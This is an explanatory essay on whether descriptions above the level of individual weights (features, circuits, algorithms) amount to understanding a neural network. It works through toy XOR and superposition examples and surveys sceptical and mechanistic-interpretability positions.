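# Can explanations above the level of individual weights count as understanding a neural network?

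## Weights, levels of explanation and what understanding means

A neural network is a computer program that passes numbers through many simple units. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the next. An automated procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them bit by bit until the outputs are good enough. The language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, and the largest can have trillions of weights.

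Anyone who has a neural network's file can print every weight and record every activation, the value a unit takes while the network processes a particular input. Nobody thinks that doing this is enough to understand the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to look inside these systems, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) points out that engineers understand the hardware down to its logic gates, the software is a well-defined series of matrix multiplications, and the developers wrote the training objective themselves. Even though they know all this, they cannot predict from it what the finished model will be able to do.

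Researchers explain networks at levels above individual weights, from single units up to algorithms and even beliefs, but people disagree about whether this amounts to understanding. Sceptics think trained networks are too complicated to be understood this way. Some researchers accept an explanation only if it is built up from the network's own parts. Others point out that biologists and economists explain a good deal without mentioning atoms. Still others care mainly about whether an explanation works when someone uses it.

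### A network small enough to read

Much of the dispute already has a counterpart in a network with nine weights. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias, which training also sets and which counts here as one more weight), and usually puts the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is relu, where relu(z) means the larger of z and 0. Units sit in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the layer before it as input. Take two inputs, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), a middle layer of two units, and an output unit that only adds:

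y = relu(x1 + x2) − 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

The four weights from the inputs to the middle layer are all 1, and the two middle units have biases of 0 and −1. The output unit has weights of 1 and −2 and a bias of 0. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) uses the same network as an example, but with an extra relu on the output. There are only four possible inputs to check, and the extra relu doesn't change the output for any of them.

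| x1 | x2 | First middle unit: relu(x1 + x2) | Second middle unit: relu(x1 + x2 − 1) | Output y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on. Logicians call this function XOR, and textbooks include it because Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the simplest kind cannot compute it.

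There are at least three ways to describe this network. One is to list its nine numbers. Another is to give the procedure, which is to count the inputs that are on and, if the count is above one, subtract two for each step above. The third is to state only the function, "exactly one input is on". All three descriptions are true, but they are good for different questions. If the inputs are 0.5 and 0.5, the function as stated does not cover the case, but anyone who knows the procedure can see that only the total matters and that the output will be 1. If an engineer changes the −2 to −1, the correction only cancels the excess, so the output stays at 1 when both inputs are on, and the network becomes an "at least one" detector. This is nearly obvious from the procedure. Finding it from the list of numbers requires working through the table again, and the function alone doesn't help.

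Jurafsky and Martin chose these weights by hand, so the explanation came before the network. Training instead starts from random weights, runs examples through the network, measures the error, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions the outputs are right, though nobody needed to have a procedure in mind. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner separate two resulting obstacles to understanding. Training does not produce an explanation along with the network, and an explanation that someone later finds may not be simple. A trained XOR network would present only the first obstacle, and someone could probably work out the explanation by hand in an hour. How serious the second is for a large model depends on how far its workings can be compressed, which is the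 focus of the sceptics' argument.

### Marr's three levels

The standard way of sorting such descriptions comes from the study of vision. David Marr (1982), a neuroscientist, thought that studying perception through neurons alone was as hopeless as studying bird flight through feathers alone. He proposed that any machine that processes information needs explaining at three levels, and used a cash register as an example. The computational level covers what the machine does and why. The register adds because a shopper who buys nothing should pay nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the bill, and a refund should cancel a purchase. Marr notes that conditions of this sort are enough to define addition. The algorithmic level covers how the machine adds, including which numerals it uses and which steps it follows, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The implementation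 level covers the physical device that carries out these steps. A child with a pencil and a machine full of transistors may be running the same algorithm.

Marr took the levels to be only loosely connected, so an answer at one leaves a wide choice at the next. For example, the small counting network gives 1 when exactly one input is on, and so does y = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1), which compares the inputs instead of counting them. One of its middle units responds when the first input exceeds the second, the other responds to the reverse, and the output adds them. The two networks agree on all four binary cases but differ when both inputs are 0.5, where the counting network gives 1 and the comparing network gives 0. They compute the same function on binary inputs using different algorithms, so testing their outputs on those inputs can't distinguish them.

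It is less clear where the weights belong. They seem to belong to the implementation level, where *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places artificial neurons and circuits. But weights are not hardware in the way a gear is, because the same weight file can run on many kinds of chip. An older version of the scheme, in Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, fits better. It has four levels, including one between algorithm and hardware that describes how particular mechanisms carry out the algorithm. The nine numbers fit on that level, and the chip belongs on the hardware level below it.

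This also helps with the puzzle that Keller and Eisenmann describe, in which we seem to know every level already: the objective, the matrix multiplications and the logic gates. The network does the same kind of arithmetic before training, when it produces gibberish, as after training, when it can do mathematics, so the matrix multiplications cannot be the algorithm that accounts for the difference. The missing level is Marr's middle one, the procedure the network learned, which nobody wrote down.

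The training objective alone can explain some of a model's behavior. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Ku and colleagues describe how McCoy and others inferred from this that a model should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where frequency ought to be irrelevant. When McCoy and others asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29. Their reasoning explains this difference without examining any weights, but it leaves open how GPT-4 counts at all.

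### The ladder from weight to belief

Marr's levels sort questions, but researchers also need names for the things they describe, which can be roughly ordered by size. The right-hand column below gives a schematic example of a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, based on an illustration in He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024).

| Rung | In the counting network | In a language model |
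| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | the −2 into the output unit | one number among billions |
| Neuron | the second middle unit, positive only when both inputs are on | a unit that responds to plural nouns |
| Feature | how many inputs are on | "the subject is plural", often a direction across many units |
| Circuit | both middle units and their connections to the output | the connected parts that carry this information to the verb |
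| Algorithm | count, then correct | find the subject, get its number, pick the matching verb |
| Psychological description | no use for one | "it knows that the subject is plural" |

Researchers moved to higher levels of explanation because individual parameters and neurons often don't correspond to any recognizable function, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A leading hypothesis, superposition, is that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes how the methods developed. Early work looked at individual units. Researchers later used sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from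 a large dictionary. Others traced circuits, first over the network's raw components and later over learned features, and some now study the geometry of activity across whole populations of units. The paper also warns that the features are not unique, because the same activity can be decomposed in more than one way.

Hardly any researchers explain networks only in terms of individual weights. Even mechanistic interpretability, which explains behaviour by a network's internal parts and their causal interactions, deals mostly in features and circuits, and it usually finds them by running the network and observing the activations. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) is an exception. It studies language models that receive another network's weights as text and cannot run it, a task the paper compares to reading a program. An argument against all explanation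 above the weights would therefore rule out most interpretability research, including the most careful work. The main disagreement is about how far above the weights an explanation can go and what evidence each level requires.

### Why the weights do not settle which level explains

A network's weights, together with its input and any random draw the program makes in choosing its next word, determine every activation, and therefore every feature and every step of the algorithm. A natural objection is that higher-level explanations then add nothing. Philosophers say that the higher-level facts supervene on the lower-level ones, meaning that the higher-level facts can't differ unless the lower-level ones do. But the lower-level facts can differ while the higher-level ones stay the same. If an engineer doubles the weights into the first middle unit of the counting network and halves the weight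 leading out of it, the network follows the same procedure with different weights.

The lower-level facts that determine a network's function or beliefs have to include some facts about the world outside the weight file, because what the network's states are about depends partly on how people and surroundings connect to it. For example, a user who reads an output of 1 as "no" can use the same nine numbers to check whether the two inputs match.

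Even if all that is true, it does not follow that a network must be explained in terms of its weights. Electric charges in memory chips determine the weights. If a description were redundant whenever lower-level facts determined what it describes, descriptions of weights would be redundant too, and the only proper explanation of a chatbot would be in terms of electrons. Few people who favour the weights would accept this, so they need some further reason for stopping at that level.

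The counting network gives the same output for (0, 1) as for (1, 0). Someone working only with the numbers sees two calculations that happen to give the same result. The counting procedure explains why the outputs match, since only the count reaches the output, and what would make them differ. A patient reader of the weights could find this reason by noticing that the input weights are all equal. But that is a fact about the pattern in the weights, and someone who notices it has already begun to explain the network above the level of individual weights.

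Marr made the same point with a bottle of gas. Physicists describe its temperature and pressure without an equation for each particle, and then try to show that this description is consistent with the particle-level one. Supervenience requires this consistency, so a higher-level account of a network is wrong if it implies outputs that the weights do not produce. But supervenience does not guarantee that a good higher-level account exists. The weights of some network might determine its behaviour in a way that has no pattern worth naming. Williams and colleagues hold that lower-level mechanisms are no more real than higher-level ones, and that the right level depends on what the researcher is trying to do. That may be true, but supervenience alone does not show it.

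### Tests of understanding

Philosophers of science have developed fairly specific tests for understanding, and Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* collects the main ones. A feeling of insight is a poor test, since people have had it about explanations that explained almost nothing. To understand why something happened, a person needs an explanation that leaves out irrelevant information and is correct at least in its central points, though it may idealize heavily. The person also has to accept the explanation with some justification and be able to reason with it.

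Alison Hills holds that a person who understands why something is true can follow an explanation of it, put the explanation in their own words, derive the fact from it, and do the same for similar but not identical cases. The last ability, which amounts to answering questions about what would happen if things were different, is the most relevant here. For Henk de Regt, a theory is intelligible to people who can see what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. Crook and Kästner add the ability to intervene and control, or at least to say what intervention would work. A separate tradition, which Beisbart traces to Friedman and Kitcher, looks for unification, where one pattern of argument covers many cases. For example, the equations of fluid flow explain the weather and also systems quite unlike it.

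The procedure for the counting network does well here. Suppose the network must now detect when exactly one of three inputs is on. The old formula fails when all three are on, because 3 − 4 is −1. A person who understands the procedure will see that the correction overshoots by one at a count of three, and will add a third middle unit, relu(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2), with a weight of 1. This brings the output to 0, and the same idea extends to more inputs. Someone who had only memorized the nine numbers could reproduce the original table without knowing how to adapt the network.

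These tests have a problem that matters much more for large networks. Anyone with the file and enough computers can answer a what-if question by changing a weight or an input and running the network again. If that counts as understanding, every well-equipped laboratory already understands every network it owns, and the puzzle at the start disappears. De Regt's condition rules this out, since running the network is exact calculation, but it also makes understanding depend partly on the person. Crook and Kästner accept that a model that is opaque to a layperson may not be opaque to an expert. Some philosophers go further and treat understanding as a kind of skill.

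The tests are also easiest to meet at different levels of explanation. Correctness is easiest to achieve near the lowest level, where an account can be exact. Accounts near the highest level can be short enough to hold in mind, which makes unification and reasoning without calculation easiest there. Two people can agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether anyone understands it, because they differ on how much each test matters.

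### The network, its training and the world

People who say they want to understand a neural network may mean any of three things. They may want to know how the trained network, with its current weights, turns inputs into outputs. They may want to know how training produced those weights. Or they may want to use the network to understand something else, such as the climate or the brain.

Someone can know how a network was trained without knowing how it works. A student can know every step of the training method and all four examples in the XOR table, and still be unable to say whether a particular run produced a network that counts, compares, or does something messier. In developmental interpretability, which He and colleagues describe, researchers make inferences about a network's computations from the way it learned. That is a reason to study training closely, but the trained network still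 has to be explained separately.

Whether scientists can use an opaque network to understand the world is a different question from whether they understand the network, and philosophers disagree about it. Emily Sullivan argued in 2022, by Beisbart's account, that a complex and opaque model can still help scientists understand phenomena. Crook and Kästner make a related case for neuroscience, arguing that scientists can learn about the brain from accurate models even though such models may be harder to understand. Beisbart is more cautious and uses the example of weather forecasting. In 2021 Weyn and others trained an ensemble of 32 networks that predicted the weather almost as well as a leading physics-based model, using hardly any knowledge of how weather works. A scientist who gets a correct forecast from these networks can argue that it follows from the starting conditions and the premise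 that the atmosphere behaves as the network's function describes. That premise may well be true, but it mentions no recognizable law, cause or mechanism.

Lemos and others recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on the orbits of the planets, but they had built Newton's second and third laws into the set-up. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". With an ordinary network, scientists usually cannot tell whether it contains an explanation. To find out, they would have to break its function down into assumptions about things like pressure and moving air, which means describing the network well above the level of its weights.

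## The sceptical view: trained networks are too complex to understand

Breaking a network's function down into recognizable assumptions requires a description of the network far shorter than its weights. Sceptics doubt that capable networks have one. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognize objects, and that students learn to understand those lines in an ordinary course. But training then produces millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who feels they grasp how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

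### Why a capable network may have no short description

Lillicrap and Kording start from the premise that understanding requires a compact description, partly because people who understand a few pages of code can vary the ideas in it and solve new problems. Someone who understood the counting network could similarly extend it to three inputs. They hold this premise tentatively, and allow that people or other intelligent beings may find ways to reason about systems that have no compact description.

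Some tasks have compact solutions, but others seem not to. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has roughly 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games, assuming 800 moves with 100 options each, and nobody knows a compact way to judge a position. The number of games doesn't fully explain this difference, because Nim, a game in which players take stones from piles, can have arbitrarily many positions and one short rule still gives perfect play. How quickly the useful rules run out matters more. According to Lillicrap and Kording, the useful rules for playing Go well have a heavy tail, meaning that after any small number of rules, the remaining ones still hold a lot of information about how to play better. People have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, mostly without success.

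A network with abilities like a person's has to store similar information, most of which comes from a complicated world. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No principle generates these facts, so a person has to learn them one by one. Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that people know about 30,000 categories of object and store more than a megabyte of information about their own language.

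They conclude that no compact description of such a network could perform as well as the network. A simplified model might still be useful for some purposes, such as predicting eye movements, but it would not work across the whole task. The engineering evidence they had in 2019 supported this conclusion. Researchers could not readily shrink networks for ImageNet, a standard image-sorting benchmark, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody could interpret the shrunken networks either.

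Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, argue that large networks mostly interpolate between examples instead of learning rules that a person could read. They compare learning to evolution, which blindly fits organisms to their surroundings. If they are right, even a very long list of rules would only approximate what a network does.

Others have since proved similar theorems. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program and shows that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must disagree with it on some input. This follows almost from the definition, because an explanation that agreed on every input would compute the same function and have the same shortest program. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that a system that performs well in a complex environment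 can't have a short explanation that reproduces its behaviour completely.

The strength of their result depends on how much information it takes to specify the right output for a given input. A page of text can take a lot, but ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,000 image labels, so the theorem hardly restricts explanations of the image classifiers that Lillicrap and Kording had in mind. It also doesn't establish how good an incomplete explanation can be, and Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application.

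### Understanding the training instead

Lillicrap and Kording propose that scientists study the architecture, the objective, the learning rule and the source of the data, all of which can be described compactly. The papers that introduced AlexNet, an image classifier, and AlphaGo, a Go program, already describe their networks this way, identifying the data and giving the rest in a few equations. Someone who knows this recipe can change it to make a new network, whereas someone who has only the weights of an image classifier can do little except classify the same kinds of images. Lillicrap and Kording want neuroscientists, too, to study how the brain learns to work before studying how it works.

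The current form of this programme is "learning mechanics", which Simon, Kunin and colleagues compare to the branches of physics that deal with motion and forces (*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, 2026). They see the main obstacle as complexity, not opacity, because researchers can record every step of training. The theory they hope for would predict coarse statistics, such as how a network's error falls as the network grows, rather than describe everything. They expect it to work alongside mechanistic interpretability, as physics does alongside biology.

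Training can explain some things well. *Computational origins of shape perception* describes networks of different sizes that learned from the visual experience of newborn chicks or of human adults. The smallest architecture largely failed to learn to perceive shape from either kind of experience, while the larger ones succeeded. This explains why one network has the ability and another lacks it, but not how the successful networks recognize a shape.

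The recipe also has a large gap. Lillicrap and Kording admit that there is no straightforward way to communicate the training data, since a person could hear the contents of every image read aloud without understanding them as a whole. The same architecture, objective and learning rule might produce a network that sorts dog breeds or one that finds tumours, depending on the data. People understand those three parts of the recipe, but they explain less about any particular network than the data do.

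Lillicrap and Kording allow that researchers may one day find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks. They suggest that we could recognize such a language because programmers could use it to write a powerful network for images or Go directly, with no training. They also think it may eventually be possible to understand an ImageNet network, and that if it isn't, someone should look for a proof that it is impossible.

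### A terabyte and a paragraph

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, applies a similar argument to today's language models. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. Researchers want an explanation short enough to hold in mind, which Hendrycks and Hiscott estimate at about a paragraph, or a kilobyte. The model would have to be compressed by a factor of at least a billion. If that were possible, they suggest, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

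Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that a short summary can capture a model's main tendencies, but they worry about the unusual cases it leaves out. In their view, a model needs much of its complexity for situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and these situations are often the dangerous ones.

Sceptics also think the field has a poor record. In a 2020 study, saliency maps, which are meant to show the parts of an image that matter to a network's decision, barely changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. A team at DeepMind spent months studying Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. These components did less well when the team slightly changed the task's format. In March 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, after they did worse than a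 simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

These objections are aimed at bottom-up explanation, which starts with neurons and circuits. Hendrycks and Hiscott are optimistic about working from the top down, as meteorologists do when they study weather without following each molecule. They favour representation engineering, which looks for meaningful patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or weakens them. Hendrycks and others have used it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. That still counts as higher-level explanation in this report, so Hendrycks and Hiscott are sceptical only about explanation at the level of neurons and circuits.

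Their argument from size doesn't fit this position very well, because a pattern that represents honesty is also a short description of a terabyte of weights and will also miss unusual cases. They could answer that a top-down description only has to be good enough for controlling the model, but someone who studies circuits can ask for the same lower standard. Their remaining argument is the track record, which is decent evidence against the methods people had tried by early 2025 and much weaker evidence that bottom-up explanation can't work.

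### How hard it is to find a circuit

A short explanation might exist and still be too hard to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this problem for plain layered networks like the counting network, a type of network that language models also contain. Among other questions, they asked whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that still produces the network's output when every other neuron is switched off. Checking every set of neurons is infeasible even in a small network, since 300 neurons form about 10⁹⁰ sets.

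Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete for a single input. This means anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists think no such method exists. Adolfi and colleagues classified many other questions in the same way.

| Question | Difficulty for given inputs |
| --- | --- |
| Which small set of neurons produces the output on its own? | NP-complete |
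| Which small set changes the output when someone removes it? | NP-complete |
| Which small set can carry the output for one input over to others, when someone copies its activations across? | NP-complete |
| Which small set shares a neuron with every circuit that is enough on its own? | at least as hard |
| Which neurons respond to one group of inputs and not to another? | fast |
| Which set, of any size, produces the output on its own and contains at least one neuron it can't do without? | fast |

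The hard problems remain hard even in shallow networks. Unless some widely believed conjectures are false, no efficient method can guarantee finding a circuit close to the smallest possible size. Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every possible input is even harder, because just checking a proposed circuit requires showing that there is no input on which it fails.

Current tools often remove one part of a network at a time and keep each removal that makes little difference. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example of how this can fail. The network has two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and six parts. It outputs 1 when an odd number of the parts are on.

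| Part | On when |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | x2 is on |
| 2 and 3 | x1 is on |
| 4 and 5 | exactly one input is on |
| 6 | never |

Parts 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do parts 4 and 5, so the output always equals x2 and the first part alone would be enough. But removing any one of the first five parts by itself breaks the network, so a search that removes one part at a time can discard only the sixth and stops with five. Adolfi and colleagues think limits of this kind account for many disappointing results, including circuits that look right on test data and fail elsewhere.

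These theorems concern the worst case, so they imply that some networks would defeat any fast method, but not that training produces such networks. Engineers routinely use software to solve large instances of satisfiability, an NP-complete problem, and Adolfi and colleagues show that several circuit questions can be translated into it. They add that the evidence so far does not suggest that trained networks have a structure that makes these questions easier, but they don't think researchers should give up. Hadad and colleagues settled for weaker kinds of minimality and found circuits in standard vision models using software that proves facts about networks. They could guarantee that a circuit matched its network across a continuous region of inputs, whereas circuits checked only on samples could stop matching after tiny changes to an input.

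Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a short explanation exists. Adolfi and colleagues address a different problem. They show that a small circuit can exist and be very hard to find, though it may be easy to understand once found.

### One behaviour at a time

Lillicrap and Kording ask for a description that works as well as the network, which would be a replacement for it. An explanation usually needs to do less. Someone can understand how a telephone directory works, with names in alphabetical order and a number beside each one, without knowing any of the numbers. This explanation is short and correct, even though no one could use it to make a call. A language model's knowledge of balloons might similarly consist of many facts and a few mechanisms for retrieving them. Lillicrap and Kording's argument shows that the facts take up a lot of space but has little bearing on the mechanisms. Go is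 a better example for them, because a strong player's judgement may not divide into a simple procedure and a list of entries.

Much research on circuits aims to explain a single behaviour, such as how a model copies a sequence. Rao proves that explanations limited to one region of inputs can be far simpler than explanations of a whole model. The theorems about complete explanations therefore don't rule out a good account of one behaviour.

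A sceptic can reply that even one decision may have a very long explanation. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that explains individual decisions with logical formulas, some of which take up tens or hundreds of megabytes. An earlier method, VeriX, produces formulas of only a few kilobytes, but they are much simpler. Focusing on one decision helps only if the explanation can also omit details.

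The circuit that researchers find for a behaviour may also depend on how they test for it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuit that one popular method found. If so, the researchers may have explained the model's response to certain sentences rather than the behaviour they had in mind. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) is more encouraging. It kept the task fixed, copying a sequence, and varied how common the words were. The methods found circuits with different parts that carried out the same computation. The higher-level description was therefore more stable than the list of parts, which is some evidence against the view that explanations become less reliable as they move away from the weights.

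Separate explanations could still add up to something unmanageable. If each of a model's thousands of abilities needs its own mechanism, the heavy tail remains as a long list of circuits. The list could be much shorter if abilities share mechanisms. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) discusses explanatory optimism, the conjecture that the regularities a model exploits often match the concepts people use for the same task. If true, this would help a great deal, but so far it is more a hope that guides research than a finding.

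### Small networks that resist explanation

Size alone does not explain why modern models are hard to understand, because a long description can be simple if it is regular. Suzuki and Wang give the example of the digits 01 repeated a million times, which one line of code can produce. It is also common for a small network to be hard to understand.

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. The smallest has 10 weights, handles lists of two, and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's researchers worked out this error rate from the weights, without running the network on examples. They think they more or less fully understand another network with 32 weights. They could not fully explain the next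 one they studied closely, which has 432 weights, handles lists of ten, and is right 95.3% of the time.

They did work out approximately what five of its 16 neurons compute, such as the largest number so far, or the largest apart from one particular entry. Most of the other 11 are more densely connected, and the small errors in each approximation build up. In August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described such models as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret". ARC sets a high standard, since it wants an explanation that predicts the network's accuracy at least as well as testing it on random examples with the same amount of computing. By a looser standard, the account of the five neurons would already count as partial understanding.

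At four bytes each, 432 weights take up less than two kilobytes, not much more than the paragraph Hendrycks and Hiscott had in mind. So a description can fit on a page and still explain very little. The disorder must come from the way training solved the problem rather than from the complexity of the world, because a beginner can write a program that finds the second-largest number. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to understand simple abilities first and work upwards. But it also means that some of the disorder in a trained network is unnecessary for its task, and a different way of training might leave less of it.

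ARC's researchers also passed Lillicrap and Kording's test for an intermediate language, which was whether people could build a working network directly. They built networks by hand for all three list lengths, which scored 100%, 99.99% and 99%. Each did better than the trained network, although the last needed 22 neurons instead of 16. But the researchers could not match most neurons in the trained 432-weight network to neurons in the handmade one. Passing the test showed that they understood the task, and perhaps one good way to do it, but the trained network remained partly unexplained.

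### Explanations that no single person can hold

The demand for compact explanations comes partly from the limits of human memory. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that an explanation should ideally fit in a person's short-term memory. Cell biology doesn't, yet we still say that biologists understand cells. They divide the subject up, and each relies on summaries of what the others know. The two sizes that Hendrycks and Hiscott compare, a paragraph and a terabyte, also leave a wide range for explanations of intermediate length. A long textbook takes up a few megabytes, which is thousands of times more than a paragraph but hundreds of thousands of times less than a terabyte.

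People can divide up the work only if the network has parts they can summarize separately. A biologist can use the fact that a certain protein copies DNA without tracking every atom in the protein. If every part of a network affects every other part in ways that matter, no such summary will be accurate, and adding people won't help much. This is another reason to think that disorder is a bigger obstacle than size.

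Machines could do some of the work that is too long or tedious for people. *MechRL* (2026) describes an agent that learned to remove connections from a model until only the circuit for a given behaviour remained. After training on twelve behaviours, the agent also found faithful circuits for new behaviours without a fresh search for each. This is modest evidence that the cases researchers care about are easier than the worst cases. It is consistent with the hardness theorems, which apply to any computer running any program.

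Whether understanding a network requires a compact description may depend on who is trying to understand it. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that future AI systems might understand networks that humans never could. Such a system could not fit everything it knew about a network into a paragraph for us, but it might explain the relevant part when someone asked about a particular behaviour. People would then understand many pieces of the network but would have to trust the system about how they fit together.

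ARC's longer-term plan relies even less on human readers. ARC wants algorithms that use a network's structure to estimate quantities such as the chance of a rare failure, and it describes this approach as ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not "interpretability". An engineer could make good decisions with such an estimate without being able to put the explanation behind it into their own words, one of the abilities Hills requires for understanding.

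## The view that understanding must be built up from the network's own parts

An engineer who relied on ARC's estimates might know how often a network fails without knowing why. Many interpretability researchers also want to explain why, using parts of the network that someone has identified and tested. By their standard, "the model finds the subject and picks the matching verb" is a guess until someone can point to the units that perform each step and the connections between them.

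The standard is this strict because different procedures can give the same outputs, as the counting and comparing networks do. With a large model, nobody can be sure they have tried the inputs that would tell two procedures apart. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn the standard into a definition. A mechanistic explanation must be about the model itself, refer to things actually present in it, trace causes step by step, and be falsifiable. They also state the underlying assumption that networks contain explanations people can extract.

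### Weights as compiled code

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, set out the programme after studying InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, one neuron at a time. They claimed that networks contain features people can study and name, that weights join these features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits turn up in different networks. Their best-known example is a neuron that responds to cars and takes input from neurons that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights from the window neuron are positive in the upper part of the car neuron's input area and negative in the lower part, and the weights from the wheel neuron are the reverse, so windows above wheels activate the car neuron.

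That is a higher-level explanation, but anyone can check it against the weights or by showing the network an upside-down car. The team also set every weight by hand for a family of neurons that detect curves, using only their account of how the neurons worked, and the result behaved much like the trained originals. The curve result is stronger evidence of understanding than ARC's handmade networks, which solved their task without resembling the trained ones, though it covers a very small part of one network.

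The idea comes from reverse engineering software. A compiler turns readable source code into machine instructions and throws away the names and comments, and a reverse engineer works backwards from the instructions. In an informal note, Olah compares a network's parameters to the compiled program, its architecture to the machine that runs it, its activations to the memory, and its neurons, or directions across several neurons, to the variables. On this comparison, a network's size isn't a reason to give up, since people reverse engineer very long programs a piece at a time.

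The comparison between a trained network and a compiled program is weaker in two places. First, a compiled program came from source code, so a readable version certainly exists. Nobody wrote one for a trained network, and Lillicrap and Kording doubt that one exists. Second, a reverse engineer can usually work out where in memory one variable ends and the next begins, while interpretability researchers have spent most of the years since 2020 on the equivalent problem in networks.

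### More features than neurons

The first difficulty for this view was that some neurons seemed to do several jobs. One in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations and Korean text, among other things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make a network hard to understand, just as a program is hard to read when a variable can mean any of several unrelated things.

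Superposition is one explanation for why a neuron responds to several features, but people often confuse the two. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes them and gives other ways this can happen. Suppose one feature increases the activation of two neurons, and another increases the first neuron's activation and decreases the second's. Both neurons respond to both features, but there are only two features for two neurons, and anyone who looks along the right directions can read them separately. With superposition, there would be more features than neurons.

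A small example shows how this can work. Take a layer of two units that only add, and store three features in it as directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the active features' directions. A later unit reads a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the feature's corresponding number, adding the results, and applying ReLU.

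| Features on | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one feature is on, the readings are perfect, because relu removes the small negative interference from the others. With two on, both readings drop to half strength, and with all three on they fall to zero. So the method works well only when features rarely occur together, which is plausible for things like Korean text and academic citations. It also makes the units hard to label, since the first unit goes up for A and down for both B and C, and no sensible name describes that combination.

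Researchers who accepted this explanation largely stopped reading neurons and began training sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations x as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each d is a direction from a learned dictionary and each f is how strongly that direction is present. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ), which pushes most of the f's to zero. For the little layer above, the ideal dictionary contains A, B and C. Bricken and colleagues rewrote a layer of 512 neurons as more than 4,000 features, including one for DNA sequences and another for legal language, and human raters found these much easier to interpret than the neurons.

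The penalty creates another problem. When A and B are on together, the dictionary can describe the result as A plus B, with a penalty of 2λ. A fourth entry pointing along (0.5, 0.87) would describe the same activations with a penalty of λ. When A and B often occur together in the training text, the penalty therefore favors giving the pair its own entry, even if no later part of the network treats the pair as one thing. A dictionary learned from activations partly reflects the text that produced them. The autoencoder is also a second network that only approximates the first, so the model performs worse when researchers replace the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions.

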